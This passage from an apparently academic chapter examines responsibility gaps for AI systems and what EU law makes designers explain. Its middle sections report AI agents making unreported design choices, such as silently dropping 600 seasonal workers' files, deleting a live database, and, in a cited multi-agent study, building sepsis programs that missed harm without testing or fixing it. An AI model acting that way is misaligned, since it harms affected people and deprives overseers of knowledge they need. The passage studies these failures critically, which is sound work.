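Kuilman also doesn't say how to weigh the three criteria when they point to different people. A volunteer who writes free software may influence thousands of systems without earning anything from them or being able to change other people's copies. Taxpayers benefit from the city's savings, but few have any influence over its model. The exception for misuse is also hard to apply. If another city buys the model and uses it to refuse benefits automatically, the supplier can call this misuse, but the supplier's own advertising may have made it predictable.

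Kuilman's version also can't replace the original tracing condition, because it doesn't require anybody to understand the system. A council can influence a design, benefit from it and have the power to end it while understanding nothing about it. It would be better to use Kuilman's criteria to decide who has a duty to understand the system, or to pay someone who does.

### Do responsibility gaps exist, and are they always bad?

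Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a way to close responsibility gaps. Daniel Tigard argues that there is no such gap, because holding people responsible involves several different practices. When nobody deserves blame, we can still ask people to explain themselves, make amends and behave differently in future. This fits the case of the widowed applicants well, since the supplier and the city have plenty to do even if neither was at fault.

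Tigard's argument shows that victims of an unforeseeable harm may still have someone to turn to, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the right person. The city may tell a woman who has lost her home that the supplier is responsible, while the supplier tells her that the city is. She then has no answer, whether or not philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Moral crumple zones are a further problem, because the wrong person may answer for the harm and everyone may be satisfied that somebody has.

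John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that we should sometimes welcome them. Some choices are tragic because every option involves a serious wrong. An official with only enough emergency money for one of two desperate families may feel guilty for years, whichever family they choose. Letting a machine decide could spare the official that burden without passing it to a colleague.

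This is a real benefit, but it is limited in design because somebody still has to decide whether the machine should favour the larger family, the one that applied first, or neither. That person makes the tragic choice in advance, for families they will never meet. Choosing in advance is probably easier to live with, and a general rule may be fairer than a decision made under pressure. But the person who set the rule can still explain it, and the family that was not chosen can reasonably ask them to.

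### When AI makes the design choices

Tigard's and Danaher's arguments are both easier to make if a person designed the machine, but AI now does much of that work. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Infobae, which reported the figures in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, adds that engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

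An engineer can make every important design decision and have an AI agent write the code, but in practice instructions leave some decisions open. Suppose the city's engineer tells an agent to train a model that finds applications with errors. The agent leaves out 600 old files because the income for some months is missing. Many of these files belong to seasonal workers, who had no payslips for the months when they weren't working. The program runs and passes its tests, but nobody at the city decided to train the model on fewer seasonal workers, and nobody knows that it happened.

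Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn against explaining such failures by calling a system "autonomous". Engineers use the word for a system that can work without a prompt at each step, but to a philosopher it can mean the ability to adopt moral principles, which makes someone responsible. Confusing the two meanings hides the human decisions behind a failure. If an agent deletes a company's live database, for example, somebody defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. The human decision is harder to see in the case of the missing files. The engineer made no rule about incomplete files, but did decide to let the agent handle whatever the instructions left out.

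A reviewer might notice the problem, but may have too much code to read. According to Anthropic's filing, the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If reading time grows in proportion to the amount of code, ten minutes of daily reading in 2024 would have become more than seven and a half hours.

In the studies that Green cites, people were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong, which is also a reason for caution. These studies mostly concern predictions about people, and code is easier to check in some ways because a reviewer can run and test it. Testing helps with ordinary bugs but less with the 600 files, because the program does exactly what the agent intended, and the reviewer would have to notice that leaving the files out was a choice.

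An organisation that relies on review can measure how well the review works. The city could hide ten harmful choices in the agent's code, such as dropping incomplete files or using a yearly income in place of monthly figures, and count how many its reviewers find. If they find three, the city shouldn't tell the council that a person has checked the design. Reviewers could also write down how they would handle incomplete files before they see what the agent did. The same method has helped people work with predictions, though it may not help as much with code.

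### Teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which recreates the problem of many hands inside the software. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Both could not be met, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To reach the first goal, the program had to treat at least 27 people, which costs

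(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other. Either a single agent built the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most versions about 30 times and measured the share of sepsis cases that each program caught.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and no more than about 5 with the remaining two. However, more capable models didn't consistently do worse in teams. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points.

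The researchers had another Claude model read the agents' logs. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did. Team agents also tended to stay within their own part of the task. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovering the harm and trying to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This adjustment can't prove what caused the gap, and it explained much less of the gap in the news task.

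Changing how the teams worked produced stronger evidence. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked well with three models but unevenly with the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with the team. On the sepsis task, this brought all five models back to about the level of a single agent, but on the news task one model improved only partly.

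The results may not apply to other companies' models, and they don't show that human teams would behave the same way. But they resemble what happened with the four teams at the city, where each team checked its own change and nobody checked the total.

A safety lead that is an AI agent can prevent harm, but it can't answer for harm in the way that tracing requires. It has no job to lose and no money to pay compensation, and nobody could fairly tell a patient's family that it was to blame. A person still has to decide whether the team needs a safety lead and what its safety specification should contain.

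### A design choice that no person made

In the sepsis experiment, nobody told the agents how many missed cases were acceptable in return for lower costs, but their programs still fixed that trade-off. If a hospital used one of those programs, would that trade-off be under meaningful human control?

The tracking condition requires the choice to respond to the relevant human reasons. A written safety specification made the programs more cautious, which suggests some response to reasons. But dividing the work among nine agents also changed how many sepsis cases the programs caught, although the goals and costs were the same. The number of agents is no reason to let more patients die, so a design that depends on it so heavily is not tracking the hospital's reasons, even if the result happens to be acceptable. A hospital could test for this by giving the same instructions to one agent and to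 a team of agents, then comparing the programs.

Tracing responsibility is easier in this case than it looks. Whoever set the two goals could have found out with simple arithmetic that the goals conflicted. In a real hospital, that person could have understood that the agents would have to choose between lives and money, and could fairly be asked why they left that choice to the agents.

The case of the city's missing files is harder, because the engineer had no particular reason to expect a choice there. The supplier of the agent and the head of the benefits office meet Kuilman's criteria, so they can be asked to repair the harm, but nobody knew enough to prevent it. To satisfy the original condition, the city would have to make somebody aware of the choice before launch. It could require the agent to list every place where its instructions left something open, what it did there and what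 else it could have done. A named person would then adopt or reverse the choices that matter.

That person can't read thousands of entries, and making them sign for everything would only create another moral crumple zone. The city could have agents retrain the model with each alternative, and with combinations of them, to find which choices affect the number of innocent people flagged in each group. Putting the 600 files back might lower the rate for seasonal workers by 3 points, while most of the other choices might make no difference. The head of the office could reasonably be expected to understand the ten or twenty choices that matter. This method would still miss effects on groups that nobody thought to compare.

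Adopting the agent's choice also gives the city a reason it can offer for it. All that actually happened may be that the agent left out incomplete files, and any reason the agent gives may have been produced afterwards. But the person who kept the choice should be able to say why, and the council can question that reason.

This works only while somebody can understand the choices. If AI agents design a training method that none of the organisation's researchers can follow, a signature on it shows who will answer for the consequences, but not that anyone can understand what the system can do. The design would therefore fail the tracing condition even if the signer was willing to take all the blame.

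## What does the law require designers to explain?

In the European Union, builders of high-risk systems will soon have to write down the reasons for their main design choices, but mostly for regulators to read. People the system scores can ask for an explanation of a decision, but learn little from it about the design. After someone is injured, a court can order a company to hand over design records, although the new rules on this exclude several kinds of harm. From here on, the invented city is in the EU.

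### What regulators can ask for before deployment

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. Others appear on a list of sensitive uses that includes judging eligibility for public benefits, so the city's score would very probably count as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. An organisation that uses a system is the deployer. The city would be both, because it commissioned the model for its own benefits office.

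Before launch, the provider must compile technical documentation, which it then has to keep up to date. The list of contents, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, asks for much more of the design explanation than a typical model card does. Here are some of the items, with what the city might write:

| What the Act asks for | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| Key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions | The model predicts any error, because the old files don't separate fraud from honest mistakes. We assume that investigators found most of the errors in the files they opened. |
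| What the system is designed to optimise for | Finding as many errors as possible in the applications that investigators have time to check. |
| Where the data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned them | Past applications, labelled with investigators' findings. We left out 600 files with missing income. |
| Accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes | The model flags 8% of innocent seasonal workers and 7% of other innocent applicants. Some eligible people may stop claiming. |
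| Test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible | Report of 12 May, signed by the engineer who ran the tests. |

Filling in the third row could be useful in practice. If an AI agent had dropped the 600 files without reporting it, someone at the city would have to find that out to describe how the data were cleaned.

The list still omits some of what the council would want to know. The city must state the model's intended purpose, but it doesn't have to say why it chose that purpose over finding people who had never claimed. It must give a rationale for its key choices, but the list doesn't mention rejected alternatives or the names of the people who made the choices. The city also decides which choices are "key", and an engineer who kept the standard threshold of 0.5 without thinking about it would probably not include it.

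For most of the listed uses, including benefits, providers check their own compliance, so nobody outside the city has to read the file before launch. Regulators can demand it later but must keep it confidential. The public gets a short entry in an EU database. In Bovens's terms, the city is accountable for its reasons only once a regulator asks about them.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they run. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. Organisations are supposed to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and other laws may require longer. If the city kept its logs for only six months, a court that asked two years later why the model had flagged a particular applicant could still read the technical documentation, but the log of her case would be gone.

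Providers must give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how to interpret its output. A supplier's instructions could, for example, warn officials that a high score means a likely error but does not show whether anyone lied. Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises the Act as expecting that overseers should know the system's limits and their own tendency to trust it too much, and should be able, where appropriate, to disregard, override or stop it. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how companies should achieve this. The evidence on human oversight gives companies little reason for confidence that they can. But the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight the system needs, so a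 regulator could ask the city why it thought two minutes per file was enough.

These duties have not started yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What an applicant can ask for after a decision

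An applicant's main rights come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits, in principle, decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene and the right to contest the decision. Other articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

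An organisation might try to avoid these duties by saying that somebody else made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores. It would not say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

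The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, the agency wouldn't have to give the woman an explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

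Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The city's duties could likewise depend on how its official behaves, though the Court's case involved two separate companies. If the official passes on nearly every high-scoring file and the city then holds back the payments, the score probably counts as a decision. If the official reads 1,000 of these files and passes on only 800, the city can argue that a person decides. If that argument succeeds, the official's careful review would deprive those 800 applicants of their right under the GDPR to an explanation of the score.

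In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

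The Court held that people in her position have a "genuine right to an explanation", contrary to Wachter and colleagues' 2017 argument that the GDPR contained no such right. The agency has to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. The agency also can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse.

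The word "actually" is important in that ruling. If the phone company received a different result from the one the customer saw, the agency has to explain the difference. A plausible general account of credit scoring would not be enough.

Even so, the right mostly concerns the decision and how the system behind it works. The "principles" arguably include the reasons for treating certain facts as signs of risk, and official guidance that the Court cites mentions the rationale behind a decision. But the Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant who received such a counterfactual explanation from the city still wouldn't learn the reasons for the design.

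Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure, even if a person made the final decision. Anyone significantly affected by the decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 800 applicants could therefore ask for an explanation even if the official had read their files carefully. But each explanation would cover only one decision, and it would come from the deployer, who in many cases bought the system and never learned the reasons for its design.

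### Can a company refuse because its model is a trade secret?

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law supported Dun & Bradstreet, because it generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

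The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the agency to list scores it had produced by the same rule over a year, so that the customer could check her own score. If such a list would expose other people's finances, the authority or court has to examine the list first.

This is much better than letting a company judge its own claim to secrecy. But the customer still has to trust someone else's reading of the evidence, and that person needs enough technical knowledge to notice a false explanation. The process can also take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, and the customer was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

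The city has less need for secrecy because it has no competitors, but its supplier does have competitors and may object to disclosure. The city can best deal with this when it signs the contract, while it can still choose a supplier that will let it explain the model.

### What regulators and courts can ask for after harm

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national regulator. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider usually has 15 days to report from when it or the deployer learns of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the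 system in ways that could interfere with a later search for the cause.

The regulator can also ask for the technical documentation, so an incident report can lead to questions about the design. But somebody first has to recognise the incident, and the city might treat each wrongly flagged applicant's complaint as an ordinary payment dispute.

People harmed by defective products may be able to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault. The directive now covers AI and other software (Covington, 2025). It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a correction changed the date (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

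The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Financial loss or discrimination alone is not enough for a claim. A patient burned by a faulty radiation machine would have a claim, but the seasonal worker who lost her home when the city withheld her benefit probably would not, unless the experience had made her ill.

The burned patient's main difficulty is that the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can understand. Reed Smith expects that companies may have to compile and sort material for this purpose, as well as hand over existing documents.

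The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows that the machine did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product's technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its connection with her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

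These rules make good design records valuable to a manufacturer. If the patient shows that a software fault probably caused her overdose, the manufacturer needs evidence to the contrary, such as dated tests of the exact version in her machine. That evidence will be hard to provide if the company can't identify which version it tested.

Companies have less incentive to record doubts and disagreements, because a court can order them to hand over an engineer's warning only if someone wrote it down. The AI Act partly corrects this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to record their key choices and the reasons for them. A claimant might argue that missing documentation breaks a mandatory safety rule and so triggers the presumption of a defect, but courts have not yet decided whether to accept this argument.

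Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many have been slow. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more states have probably finished since.

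The national laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption for complex products, although the directive doesn't expressly allow states to vary this. States have some freedom to decide whether manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany generally allows this defence but Finland does not, so the same faulty software could lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

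### Should builders have to justify a system before they can use it?

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, argue that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its provider has justified it to a public authority and received a licence. Justifying a system requires more than explaining it, because the provider has to name a standard and prove that the system meets it. Their standards come mostly from the GDPR and include treating people fairly, using accurate data and collecting no more data than the purpose requires.

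In one of their examples, researchers found that people who had searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease tended to move their computer mouse with tiny tremors that only software could detect. Under a licensing system, a healthcare provider might get permission to use this for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to discriminate against people who might be ill would not. The authority would judge a system's purpose as well as its accuracy. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam had less influence over purpose than over any other design choice.

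Malgieri and Pasquale think that regulators who wait for harm are at a disadvantage. Companies often have far more resources than regulators and can treat small fines as a cost of doing business. Withdrawing a popular system can also hurt its users. When Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023, many users were distressed to lose it. Malgieri and Pasquale still think the authority was right to act, but a check before launch could have avoided the dilemma.

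Requiring the provider to prove its case can change the outcome even with the same evidence. The city's retrained model showed a gap of 1 percentage point between innocent seasonal workers and other innocent applicants, but the true gap could have been as large as 2.8 points. This evidence can't establish whether the model exceeds the city's 2-point limit, so whichever side has to prove its case, the seasonal workers or the city, will fail. If the city has to prove it, it will have to test more applications before it can launch.

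Malgieri and Pasquale called the draft AI Act a "timid" version of what they wanted. They objected that it covered too few systems, didn't mention fairness as a principle and kept providers' documentation confidential. The last objection still applies to the final Act. They wanted the justification, or at least a summary, made public so that people could use it to challenge decisions.

They also anticipate objections to licensing. Critics of the draft Act had doubted whether the bodies that write technical standards were equipped to judge civil rights questions. Malgieri and Pasquale agree that these bodies would need investment, but would use them until something better exists. In the United States, companies might claim that licensing restricts free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare licensing to requiring a parade permit, which protects public safety without controlling what the marchers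 say. To limit the cost to small companies, they would start with the largest companies and the most troubling uses. They concede that a small start-up can also do serious harm, for example by scoring students, so they would give small companies lighter duties rather than a complete exemption.

A harder problem is that a licensing authority can judge only the evidence available before launch. Amsterdam's reviewers approved Smart Check before the pilot revealed its bias against women and Dutch nationals, so a licensing authority might well have approved it too. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that regulators would have to keep monitoring licensed systems, and suggest audits and licence renewals. An authority could also first license only a pilot of a fixed size, then use the results to decide whether the city may continue.

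Licensing would also encourage builders to present the best arguments for a design instead of their real reasons, and those arguments would be less useful to someone investigating a later incident. An authority could deal with this by asking for dated design records along with the justification.

The idea has some political support in the UK, where Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September 2026 that high-risk systems require prior approval and that an independent statutory body oversee AI. Crick, who advises a UK government department but writes in a personal capacity, reports that the committee also considered having a "human in the loop" insufficient. It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick adds that they need the time and authority to act on it. The committee's recommendations to the government are not current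 law. If the UK adopted them, a British city would need someone else's approval before launching a similar model, whereas the EU's rules would let the invented city approve its own.
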